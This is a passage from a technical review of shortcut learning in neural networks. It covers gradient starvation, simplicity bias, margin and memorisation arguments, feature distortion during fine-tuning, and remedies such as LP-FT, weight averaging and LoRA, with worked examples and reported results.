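$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

so that strengthening one feature leaves the model with a weaker response to the other. They prove that a stronger feature starves a weaker one in a simplified setting: a very wide network, which behaves almost linearly in its weights, trained with cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss above) on two features that partly share the same examples.

One of their experiments used Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits labelled by whether the digit is below five. The colour agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the part of the data, but in only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test. This result alone is weak evidence for starvation, because colour is the better predictor in training and any method that minimises the loss should use it. A quarter of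 the labels are wrong by design, so digit shape can predict at most 75% of them.

A change to the training objective gives better evidence. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming very confident through colour alone. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. On blank images containing only the colour, the ordinary and penalised networks both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour, but the penalised one had learned the digits well enough to outweigh it. The 68.4% is probably optimistic, because Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the penalty on the test environment.

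### Predictive features and easily extracted features

In the two-feature example, the core feature is the better predictor and the shortcut is five times larger. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is the probability that the feature's sign matches the label, which here is 100% for the core feature and 95% for the shortcut. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. They varied availability in two ways, by multiplying a feature by a constant and by passing it through layers of a random network that a model would have to undo.

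They then measured how much more a model relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier did, because some reliance can be optimal when both features are noisy. When both features were 90% predictive, networks preferred the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, networks preferred the more available feature even when it was less predictive. For a shortcut that was 85% predictive and 64 times as large as the core feature, the bias grew with network depth.

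Linear models had relatively little bias in these experiments, which seems to contradict the two-feature example, where the classifier is also linear. The difference is probably in the data. Hermann and colleagues used noisy features that overlap between the classes, so a linear model has a single best solution, and rescaling a feature does not change its predictions. In the example, the data are perfectly separable and the classifier is still far from its limit after 60 steps.

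Image backgrounds may be available simply because they are large. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each image and made the colour of each predict the label. When the circle was four times the size of the square, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle's colour, even when the square's colour was more predictive. This result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because natural backgrounds differ from objects in many ways besides size.

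Availability, unlike predictivity, has no exact definition. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of how networks learn noisy features, lists several candidates from earlier work, including whether a feature varies slowly across inputs and whether a small model can learn it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, offered a practical test. They found that models tend to prefer the features that are easiest to decode before training, so an untrained network can help predict which features a trained one will use.

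Measuring availability after training has begun is harder. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) used a kernel approximation of the network to measure a shortcut's availability while varying its correlation with the true label. The measured availability rose with the correlation, so the measure partly reflects predictivity. On Waterbirds, it also failed to detect a shortcut that the network learned slowly when a faster one was present.

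### Simplicity bias

A large feature can still be hard to use. Suppose the core feature in the example were 0 for all positive examples and −1 or +1, equally often, for negative ones. It would still determine the label, but the average of $y x_c$ would be zero, so the first step would leave the core weight at zero. A linear classifier could not separate the classes with this feature alone. A network would first have to learn hidden units that respond to the middle of the range, and meanwhile the shortcut would be reducing the loss.

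*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. A linear feature needs one piece, while a "5-slab" feature, in which positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, needs four.

In one experiment, researchers trained networks on data with one linear feature and many 5-slab features, each of which perfectly predicts the label. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values between examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slab features together had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy, so they could learn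 the slab features.

Networks behaved the same way on images made by stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone could reach 95.4% accuracy.

In the experiment most relevant to shortcuts, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature less predictive than the complex ones. They added noise to the linear feature so that it was right in 95% of cases, while the complex 7-slab features were always right. The networks still relied only on the linear feature and scored about 95% on test data. They scored 98 to 100% on the training data, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions individually. The simplicity bias lowered ID accuracy here too.

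These results come from datasets designed to have cleanly separated features, an objection Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) raise in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They define and establish the bias more rigorously for networks with one hidden layer. The extreme form, in which a network ignores everything but the simplest feature, may be less common in natural data.

A more recent account explains the preference through compression. The best compressor of a dataset minimises the length of its model plus the length of a list of the labels the model fails to predict. A complex feature takes longer to describe, so including it reduces the total length only when there are enough examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) compared such a compressor with trained networks on different amounts of data. The compressor's OOD performance matched the networks'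 on the dominant feature. However, the compressor switched abruptly from one feature to another as the data grew, while the networks shifted gradually.

### The margin argument

The explanations so far depend on the core feature being small, complex or noisy. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked whether training would still pick up a shortcut when the core feature had none of these drawbacks. Their simplest case is the two-feature example with a core feature equal to $y$ instead of $0.2y$.

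When a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss keeps increasing the weights, and their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1. In the example, it must satisfy

$$0.2\,w_c + w_s \ge 1, \qquad 0.2\,w_c - w_s \ge 1$$

and the smallest solution is (5, 0). The minority examples thus remove the shortcut completely in the limit, however few they are. Without them, only the first condition applies. Its smallest solution is (0.2, 1)/1.04, or about (0.19, 0.96), which gives an example with a flipped shortcut a score of 0.04 − 0.96 = −0.92. More training would not help this classifier, because it is already the limit.

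With the minority examples included, training approaches the limit slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the shortcut's share of the output, relative to the core feature's, falls only in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after training for time $t$, so it takes going from a thousand steps to a million to halve $1/\ln t$. The bound also grows with the strength of the correlation and is zero when there is no correlation. In the table, the shortcut weight is still 1.5 after a million steps, so a shortcut input seven times as strong as in training and pointing the wrong way would change the answer.

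They call this a statistical skew, and they isolated it in neural networks by duplicating examples. Their control dataset contained every image twice, once with a shortcut that agreed with the label and once with a shortcut that disagreed. They then copied the agreeing images until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Copying examples does not change the maximum-margin classifier, but the networks trained on the skewed set relied more on the shortcut.

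Real data can push even the maximum-margin classifier towards the shortcut. In the example, a core weight of 5 is enough for any number of examples. For real images, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate the classes by their core features grow with the number of images, perhaps because a larger set contains more unusual ones. Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the size of the weights needed for the whole dataset and $\|w_{\min}\|$ the smaller size needed for the minority examples alone. A classifier can save on weights by using the shortcut for the majority and the core features mainly for the minority. If the shortcut feature is +1 or −1, its weight in the maximum-margin classifier is at least

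$$1 - 2\sqrt{\|w_{\min}\| / \|w_{\text{all}}\|}$$

If the ratio is 1/16, this gives a shortcut weight of at least 0.5. Flipping the shortcut then lowers the score by at least 1, which is the full margin of the closest training examples. In the two-feature example, the ratio is 1 and the theorem's upper bound on the shortcut weight is zero, which agrees with (5, 0).

This theorem covers linear classifiers on a restricted set of tasks. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the same geometry explains some failures of deeper networks, including a drop of at least 10 points in one network's accuracy when a coloured line on each image stopped matching the class. They also conclude that no single mechanism explains every failure, even on easy tasks, so a remedy for one may not fix the others.

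### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can also fit each minority example through details that no other example shares, such as the noise in a particular photograph. We can add this to the two-feature example by taking 100 training examples, five of them minority examples, and giving each its own extra input, equal to 2 for that example and 0 for all others.

A classifier with a shortcut weight of 1 scores 1 on the majority and −1 on the minority. It can raise the score of each of the five minority examples to 1 by putting a weight of size 1 on that example's private input. Its squared weights then sum to 1 + 5 = 6. For a classifier that ignores the shortcut, the smallest possible sum is 12.5, even if it can also use the private inputs. Using the shortcut and memorising the five exceptions therefore takes smaller weights overall than using the core feature for everything.

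The maximum-margin classifier combines these options, with a core weight of about 0.91 and a shortcut weight of about 0.71. It gets all 100 training examples right, but a new minority example has no private input that the classifier was trained on, so its score is 0.18 − 0.71 = −0.53.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, made this argument for a core feature that is noisy instead of small. A classifier that uses a noisy core feature must memorise some fraction of all $n$ training examples, so the squared norm of its weights grows in proportion to $n$. A classifier that uses a less noisy shortcut must memorise only the minority of examples where the shortcut fails, so its squared norm grows with the size of that minority. If the minority is small enough, the shortcut gives the smaller weights.

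Researchers tested the effect of model size on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is the label and blond men are the smallest group. During training, they gave every group the same total weight. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit every training image had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best model that fitted every training image. Average error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

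This does not mean that larger models always rely more on shortcuts. Without the extra weight on small groups, worst-group error was high at every model size. The extra weight forces a small model to learn something that works for the minority because it cannot memorise, whereas a large model can memorise instead. In simulations, increasing model size stopped being harmful when the groups were equally large or when noise replaced the shortcut feature.

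### What pretraining changes

Pretraining shapes the features that fine-tuning starts from, and can change their relative availability. Suppose pretraining has enlarged the core feature in the example from $0.2y$ to $y$. The first step then adds 0.5 to the core weight and 0.45 to the shortcut weight, and the classifier gets every example right, with a score of 0.05 on the minority. Memorising no longer has an advantage either, because a core weight of 1 is enough for every example. Pretraining could equally enlarge the shortcut feature, which would make the problem worse.

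Researchers often measure how extractable a feature is in a language model using a probe, a small classifier that reads the feature from the model's internal representation. *MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of text-retrieval models, describes a version that counts the bits needed to transmit the feature's values with the probe's help, where fewer bits mean a more extractable feature. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that a feature's extractability after pretraining and the evidence for it in the fine-tuning data predict its influence on the fine-tuned model. The 2023 paper extends this finding to reinforcement learning.

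More pretraining can move this preference towards the intended feature. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on sentences that fitted a grammatical rule and a surface rule equally well. The models learned to represent grammatical features early in pretraining, but they came to prefer them over surface features only after much more text. A feature can thus be present in a model for a long time before fine-tuning favours it. (The reverse also holds, since Hermann and Lampinen could often still partly decode features that a trained network did not use.)

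The evidence in the fine-tuning data still matters after pretraining. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that pretrained models such as BERT did better than earlier models on tests that break a shortcut because they generalised well from the few counterexamples in the training data. When counterexamples were very scarce, the pretrained models did as poorly as models trained from scratch. The enlarged core feature behaves similarly. With no counterexamples, the maximum-margin classifier gives the two features equal weight and cannot classify inputs where they disagree, but a single counterexample tips it towards the core feature. The models in both 2020 studies are small and old by current standards, so their exact thresholds may not carry over to newer ones.

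### When extra supervision makes a shortcut possible

Each shortcut above comes from a correlation that sometimes fails. Training can also lead a model to prefer a rule that is always right for part of a task and useless for the rest. *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (Zhang, Backurs and colleagues, 2022) reports such a case in a synthetic reasoning task. Each input defines twelve variables in a chain, such as $a = +1$, $b = -a$, $c = +b$, and lists the definitions in random order. The model must classify each variable as +1 or −1.

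The intended method is to follow the chain from the start, but the last variable has an easier solution. It is the only variable that appears just once in the input, and its value is +1 if the total number of minus signs is even and −1 if it is odd. When Zhang and colleagues trained randomly initialised models on all twelve variables, accuracy on the last one rose before accuracy on almost all the others.

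To test whether this shortcut does harm, they trained one set of models on the answers for the first five variables only, and another set on those answers plus the answer for the last variable. They tested both sets on all twelve variables. The models trained with the extra answer did worse on the variables just beyond the first five, even though their training data contained strictly more information. This happened with both BERT and ALBERT, a variant that reuses the same weights in every layer. Accuracy varied considerably between training runs, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

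Pretrained versions of both models avoided the shortcut when fine-tuned on all twelve variables, and learned the last variable at the same time as the others or later. Knowledge of language does not seem to be the reason. Zhang and colleagues trained some of the attention heads in randomly initialised models, the parts that move information between positions, to copy two patterns found in pretrained BERT, one linking identical symbols and the other linking neighbouring ones. These models had seen only random sequences, but they also avoided the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pretrained models avoid it because they learn the task faster, since pretrained BERT had learned the entire chain by the time a randomly initialised BERT had learned the shortcut.

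## How fine-tuning distorts pretrained features, and ways to limit the change

Pretrained features can help a model avoid a shortcut, but full fine-tuning changes those features, which can reduce OOD accuracy even when the training data contain no shortcut. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the head and freezes the feature extractor. Full fine-tuning usually does better on ID data, but they found that linear probing often does better on data that differ a lot from the training set.

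### A two-dimensional example

Their theory uses a network with two linear layers. The feature extractor is a matrix $B$ that turns an input $x$ into $k$ features, and the head is a vector $v$ that combines the features into a prediction, $v^\top B x$. The loss is the squared error. For one training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to $B$ is

$$2\,(v^\top B x - y)\; v\, x^\top$$

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of $x$. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to all the training inputs, then $x^\top u = 0$ and no training step changes $Bu$. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features in the directions that the training data span and leaves them unchanged in perpendicular directions. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

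A small example shows why distorting pretrained features does harm. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers and the correct answer is their sum, so the true weights are (1, 1). Pretraining has already found the right feature, $B_0 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the head is a single number $v$. All the training inputs lie on the first axis, such as (1, 0), for which the answer is 1. OOD inputs can also lie on the second axis.

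Linear probing learns only $v$. Fitting the training data requires $v/\sqrt{2} = 1$, so $v = \sqrt{2}$ and the model's weights are (1, 1), which are correct on both axes.

Full fine-tuning starts with $v = 0$ and changes the head and the feature together. Call the two entries of the feature $b_1$ and $b_2$. The second entry stays at 0.71, because the training inputs have no component on the second axis. If the training steps are very small, $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ grow at the same rate, so the difference between them keeps its initial value:

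$$v^2 - b_1^2 = 0 - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Training ends when $v b_1 = 1$. The two equations then give $v \approx 0.88$ and $b_1 \approx 1.13$. On the second axis, the model's weight is $v b_2 \approx 0.62$. The model correctly outputs 1 for the input (1, 0), but it outputs 0.62 for (0, 1), where the correct output is also 1.

The feature grew along the training axis, so a smaller head was enough to fit the data. That head is too small for the second axis, where the feature did not grow. Stopping earlier would not help, because $v$ rises steadily from zero and the prediction for (0, 1) is most accurate when training ends.

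A better starting point for the head helps. If $v$ starts at 1, the same calculation gives a weight of 0.80 on the second axis. If it starts at $\sqrt{2}$, the value that linear probing finds, the training error is already zero and fine-tuning changes nothing.

### The general bound

Theorem 3.3 of Kumar and colleagues extends this to more dimensions. It gives a lower bound on the OOD loss of full fine-tuning that holds at every point during training:

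$$\sqrt{L_{\text{OOD}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

The quantities have the following meanings:

- $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over OOD inputs, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is its smallest eigenvalue. It is zero if the OOD inputs never vary from zero in some direction.
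- $S^\perp$ contains the directions perpendicular to all the training inputs, and $R_0$ contains the directions that the pretrained features respond to. The cosine measures how much the two overlap. It is zero if some direction in $R_0$ lies entirely within the span of the training data.
- $\varphi$ measures how far the initial head $v_0$ is from the ideal head $v_\star$, with $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$.
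- $w_\star$ is the vector of true weights, and $k$ is the number of features.
- $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features, measured as their distance from the ideal ones after the best possible rotation.

In the two-dimensional example, the cosine is 0.71, $\varphi$ is 2, the length of $w_\star$ is $\sqrt{2}$ and $\epsilon$ is zero. If $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, the bound is about 0.24, while the actual square root of the loss is 0.38. (Strictly, the theorem needs one more input dimension than the example has. Adding an input whose true and pretrained weights are zero satisfies this condition without changing the numbers.)

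The proof uses a conflict between the training directions and the other directions. Outside the training directions, the features keep their pretrained values, so the model is accurate there only if the head is close to $v_\star$. But the head and the features in the training directions grow together, so a head that large would come with features too large to fit the training data. In the example, a head of $\sqrt{2}$ would come with $b_1 \approx 1.58$, and the model would output 2.24 for the input (1, 0) instead of 1.

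The bound has a minus sign before $\epsilon$, even though worse features should increase the error, because Kumar and colleagues could not rule out that the errors from pretraining and fine-tuning cancel, although they think this is unlikely. The bound is therefore useful only when the pretrained features are good. With perfect features, linear probing has no OOD error. Under mild conditions, the ratio of linear probing's OOD loss to full fine-tuning's goes to zero as the pretrained features approach perfect ones.

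On ID data, the order is reversed, and full fine-tuning has the lower loss. If the pretrained features have some error, in general no head can fit the training data exactly while the features stay frozen, but full fine-tuning can adjust the features until the fit is exact.

### Results on ten datasets

The example suggests a simple remedy of training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole network. Others had already used this method, called linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT), but not to improve OOD accuracy. Kumar and colleagues prove that it avoids the OOD error entirely when the pretrained features are perfect. Linear probing alone would also be enough in that case, so the evidence for using LP-FT instead is mainly experimental.

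"Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" reports experiments on image models fine-tuned on six datasets and tested on ten out-of-distribution (OOD) sets. Most of the models were ResNet-50s, but the one fine-tuned on ImageNet was CLIP, which learns by matching images with their captions. The OOD sets differ from the training data in several ways. For example, one model was trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of object, and another was trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe.

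| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD sets. It led by about 18 to 24 points on DomainNet (with sketches as the training data) and two difficult variants of ImageNet, and by 2.5 to 6 points on the other five. The largest gap was on DomainNet, where linear probing scored 79.7% and fine-tuning 55.5%. But linear probing also did better on DomainNet's ID data, 89.4% against 84.5%, so part of its OOD advantage there may come from the fairly small training set of about 20,000 images.

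LP-FT matched or beat both other methods on every OOD dataset, allowing for the variation between runs. It also had the highest ID accuracy on every dataset except the satellite images, where it scored 51.8% and full fine-tuning scored 56.5%.

To test whether full fine-tuning had trained for too long, Kumar and colleagues chose each method's stopping point and learning rate by its accuracy on the OOD test set itself, which a developer could not normally do. Accuracy rose only to 61.3% with full fine-tuning, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. This agrees with the theorem, which applies at every point in training.

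They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features on Living-17, an animal dataset whose test images show different species from the training images. The features of ID images moved by an average of 0.0188, and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The theory correctly predicts that ID features move more, but the difference is only about 11%, whereas in the linear model the features in unseen directions do not move at all. An average distance also doesn't show whether the two sets of features moved in compatible directions. LP-FT had a much clearer effect, moving the features by only 0.0011 on ID images and 0.0009 on OOD images.

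Full fine-tuning does better than linear probing when the conditions of the theory fail, for example when the test data is too similar to the training data for distortion to matter. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of images collected in nearly the same way as the training set, full fine-tuning scored 92.3% and linear probing 82.7%. Full fine-tuning also scored about two points higher on ImageNetV2, which closely imitates ImageNet.

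The pretrained features may also be too poor to be worth preserving. When Kumar and colleagues started from a weaker pretrained model on Living-17, full fine-tuning scored 71% on the OOD images and linear probing scored 66%. With the better model, full fine-tuning scored 77.8% and linear probing 82.2%. They therefore expected the advantage of linear probing to grow as pretraining improved. All these models date from 2022 or earlier, and later models may behave differently.

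### When the training data also contain a shortcut

These ten OOD sets mostly test accuracy on new kinds of images, not on images where the correlation between a shortcut feature and the label is broken. Whether preserving the pretrained features also reduces reliance on a shortcut depends on what those features contain, as the linear model can show.

The two inputs are now a core feature and a shortcut feature, with true weights (1, 0). In training, the inputs are always equal, so a typical example is (1, 1) with the answer 1. In OOD data, the shortcut can have the opposite sign, as in (1, −1), and the answer is still 1.

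Suppose pretraining produced a feature that responds only to the core input, $B_0 = (1, 0)$. Linear probing sets the head to 1, and the model is correct on both inputs. Full fine-tuning, with a head that starts at zero, changes the feature along the training direction (1, 1), so it begins to respond to the shortcut. By the same calculation as before, the final weights are about (0.85, 0.15). The model still outputs 1 on the training data, but it outputs 0.71 when the shortcut has the opposite sign. LP-FT would have prevented this distortion.

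Now suppose the pretrained feature mixes the two inputs equally, $B_0 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. It already points along the training direction, so fine-tuning can only change its length. Linear probing, full fine-tuning and LP-FT all end with the weights (0.5, 0.5), which give an output of 0 when the shortcut has the opposite sign. Fine-tuning doesn't distort the feature in this case, and the whole error comes from the shortcut.

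The logistic classifier in the previous section is another example. It is a linear probe, with two trained weights on two fixed features, and it still relied on the shortcut. Pretrained image models probably fall between the two cases. Xiao and colleagues found that ImageNet models already use backgrounds, so on Waterbirds these models may be closer to the second case.

*A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) studies the two problems together. On a synthetic dataset, linear probing, full fine-tuning and LP-FT were all susceptible to simplicity bias. LP-FT limits distortion, but its linear-probing stage can still produce a head that relies on the simplest feature, and fine-tuning then starts from that head. The paper proposes modified linear probes that make this less likely. These probes reduced the bias in the synthetic setting and improved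 OOD generalisation on three other datasets. This suggests that whether a head is a good starting point depends on which features it uses as well as how well it fits the training data.

### Averaging with the pretrained weights

Another way to limit the change is to fine-tune the model as usual and then move its weights part of the way back. WiSE-FT, a method that Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2021, averages the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ with the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$:

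$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}}$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the pretrained model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The pretrained model must already be able to do the task at least roughly. CLIP can, because a developer can build a head for it from written descriptions of the classes. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging reduces the trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy, according to Kumar and colleagues.

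In a linear classifier, averaging the weights also averages the scores. Let $m_0$ be the pretrained model's score on some example and $m_{\text{ft}}$ the fine-tuned model's score, where a positive score means a correct answer. If the pretrained model is right and the fine-tuned one is wrong, the averaged model is right when

$$\alpha < \frac{m_0}{m_0 - m_{\text{ft}}}$$

In the previous section, the classifier had a score of −2.4 on minority examples after 60 steps. Suppose its pretrained version had weights of (5, 0), which would give those examples a score of 1. The averaged model would get them right only if $\alpha$ were below 1/3.4, or about 0.29, so an equal mixture would get them wrong. If the pretrained model also got them wrong, the averaged model would too, for any $\alpha$.

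Averaging can therefore reduce shortcut reliance that fine-tuning added, but it does not remove reliance that the pretrained model already had. This is only a rough guide for deep networks, whose scores are not linear in the weights. An improvement in average OOD accuracy could come entirely from reversing distortion, so a test of shortcut reliance should measure worst-group accuracy at several values of $\alpha$.

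### A penalty on distance

A developer can also keep the weights close to their pretrained values during training by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ keeps the weights closer to their pretrained values. If the penalty applies only to the feature extractor, a very large $\lambda$ amounts to linear probing. In the first shortcut case above, where the pretrained feature does not depend on the shortcut, such a penalty would therefore reduce the shortcut's final weight.

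The penalty does much less when the model can already use both features. Take a linear model that works directly on the core and shortcut inputs and whose pretrained weights are (0.5, 0). It ignores the shortcut but underestimates the answer. The training example is again (1, 1) with the answer 1, and minimising the squared error plus the penalty adds the same amount to both weights:

$$\frac{0.5}{2+\lambda}$$

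Adding a penalty with $\lambda = 2$ changes the final weights from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.625, 0.125). This halves the shortcut weight, but it also halves the desired increase in the core weight, so the prediction for (1, −1) stays at 0.5. The prediction for the training example falls from 1 to 0.75. The difference between the ID and OOD predictions therefore shrinks only because the ID prediction gets worse.

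The penalty depends only on how far the weights move, and here the two features need equal changes, so it favours neither. It would favour the core feature if using it required a smaller change than using the shortcut, which is plausible for some language tasks. BERT, for example, seems to have had the syntactic information needed for HANS before fine-tuning made it rely on word overlap. Utama and colleagues (2021) studied such inference heuristics in models fine-tuned on few examples, and Kumar and colleagues cite that study as one in which lighter fine-tuning improved OOD performance.

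Kumar and colleagues found that LP-FT did better on Living-17, which has no deliberate shortcut, than either an explicit penalty or training the head with a higher learning rate than the other layers.

### LoRA as a possible safeguard

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, limits the form of the change instead of its size. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W$ frozen and trains two small matrices, $P$ and $Q$, whose product is the weight update:

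$$\Delta W = \frac{s}{r}\,PQ$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then $P$ is $m \times r$ and $Q$ is $r \times n$. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $m$ or $n$, and $s$ is a scaling constant. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning updates 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 16 trains 131,072, or about 0.8% as many. Developers use LoRA mainly because it saves memory.

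Some evidence suggests that LoRA helps preserve pretrained features. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models trained with LoRA stayed closer to their pretrained knowledge and forgot less than fully fine-tuned models did. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different singular value decompositions.

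But a model can keep most of its general knowledge and still learn a shortcut, answering the new task from a single cue. Limiting the rank of the update does not rule this out. In the first two-dimensional example, all the distortion came from adding about 0.42 to one entry of the feature. That update has rank 1, so LoRA could represent it even at its lowest rank.

*Latent Space Factorization in LoRA* (2025) tested ordinary rank-16 LoRA on three image datasets with spurious correlations, using ViT-B/16, a pretrained image transformer.

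| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.5% | 90.4% |
| CelebA | 40.0% | 96.1% |
| Animals | 54.8% | 88.2% |

These gaps are large, so LoRA did not prevent the model from relying on shortcuts. The paper did not test full fine-tuning on these three datasets, so its results do not show whether that would have done better or worse. The Waterbirds figure is within the range that fully fine-tuned ResNet-50s reached in earlier work, but their architecture was different.

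The same paper proposes a variant of LoRA designed to separate task-relevant information from everything else. The variant's worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds, 43.3% on CelebA and 62.0% on Animals. All three are higher than with ordinary LoRA, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

### Tests with injected tokens

*LoRA Users Beware* (Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested LoRA on language models by inserting shortcuts into text classification data. The shortcuts were dates, country names or HTML tags, added to the training texts of only one class. They were unrelated to the task but always indicated the right class during training. Real data can contain similar cues, such as leftover web markup, and an attacker could add them deliberately.

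In the most extreme test, which used LoRA with rank 64, every training text of one class contained a single inserted date. A date was then added to all 25,000 test texts, whatever their class. A model that had learned to associate dates with class 0 put 24,686 of the texts in class 0, and one that had learned to associate dates with class 1 put 24,488 in class 1. A model trained without inserted dates split the texts much more evenly, with 14,003 in class 0.

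LoRA therefore gives no protection when one token identifies the class perfectly. However, this result alone does not show that LoRA is more vulnerable than full fine-tuning, because the training data contained no counterexamples and most training methods would probably learn the same rule.

To study the effect of rank, the researchers compared each model's accuracy on clean texts with its accuracy on texts where the tokens still indicated the right class. A large gain from the tokens means that the model relies on them. A model that is already 95% accurate on clean texts can gain at most five percentage points, so the small gains for some of the larger models may partly reflect their high accuracy on clean texts.

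The effect of rank depended on the number of inserted tokens. When half the texts in the affected class had a single inserted token, a higher rank increased the difference for a small model on IMDB, a set of film reviews. With many more inserted tokens, equal to 10% of the length of each affected text, a higher rank usually reduced the difference on IMDB. For the smallest model, with 22 million parameters, the difference fell from 20.1 points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64.

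Both patterns have exceptions. On a dataset of common-sense questions, a higher rank made little difference for several models under heavy insertion, and for one it increased the difference from 4.6 to 8.8 points. With a single token inserted per text, a 335-million-parameter model followed the expected pattern for country names and HTML tags but not for dates, where the difference fell from 4.2 to 3.6 points as the rank rose. A developer therefore cannot choose a safe rank without knowing what kind of shortcut the data contain.

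Some of the effect of rank also seems to depend on training time. The figures of 20.1 and 7.0 points for the smallest model come from runs of 500 steps. After 30,000 steps, the difference was 5.3 points at rank 1 and 4.3 points at rank 64, so most of the benefit of the higher rank had disappeared. The rank-1 model may have been slower to learn the task from the rest of the text. Longer training substantially reduced the reliance on the tokens at rank 1, but did not remove it at either rank.

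Larger models were also affected. Under heavy insertion, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small had a difference of 12.3 points after 7,500 steps. Llama-3-8B had a difference of less than one point on the same dataset, so size alone does not predict the result.

*When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), a later thesis by the first author, offers an explanation for the opposite effects of rank. An inserted token shifts the model's internal representation in roughly one direction, so a rank-1 update is enough to use it. Understanding the text requires several directions. When the tokens are few but reliable, a higher rank lets the model follow the shortcut more precisely. When there are many, the model learns the shortcut early and its gradient shrinks, leaving the extra rank for the rest of the task.

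Mateos Salles does not claim to prove this explanation, which needs different assumptions for light and heavy insertion and does not account for the exceptions. Its most useful point is that the model may need only a very simple update to learn a shortcut. If so, restricting the update's rank could limit the model's ability to learn the intended task before it limits the shortcut.

The thesis also reports results for full fine-tuning on IMDB, which the table compares with those for LoRA under heavy insertion. Each figure is the gain in accuracy, in points, when the tokens are present.

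| Model | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-embed-xs (22 million parameters) | 20.1 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| OpenELM-270M | 18.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Arctic-embed-l (335 million) | 11.6 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| OpenELM-3B | 8.6 | 1.2 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.4 | 1.1 | 6.2 |

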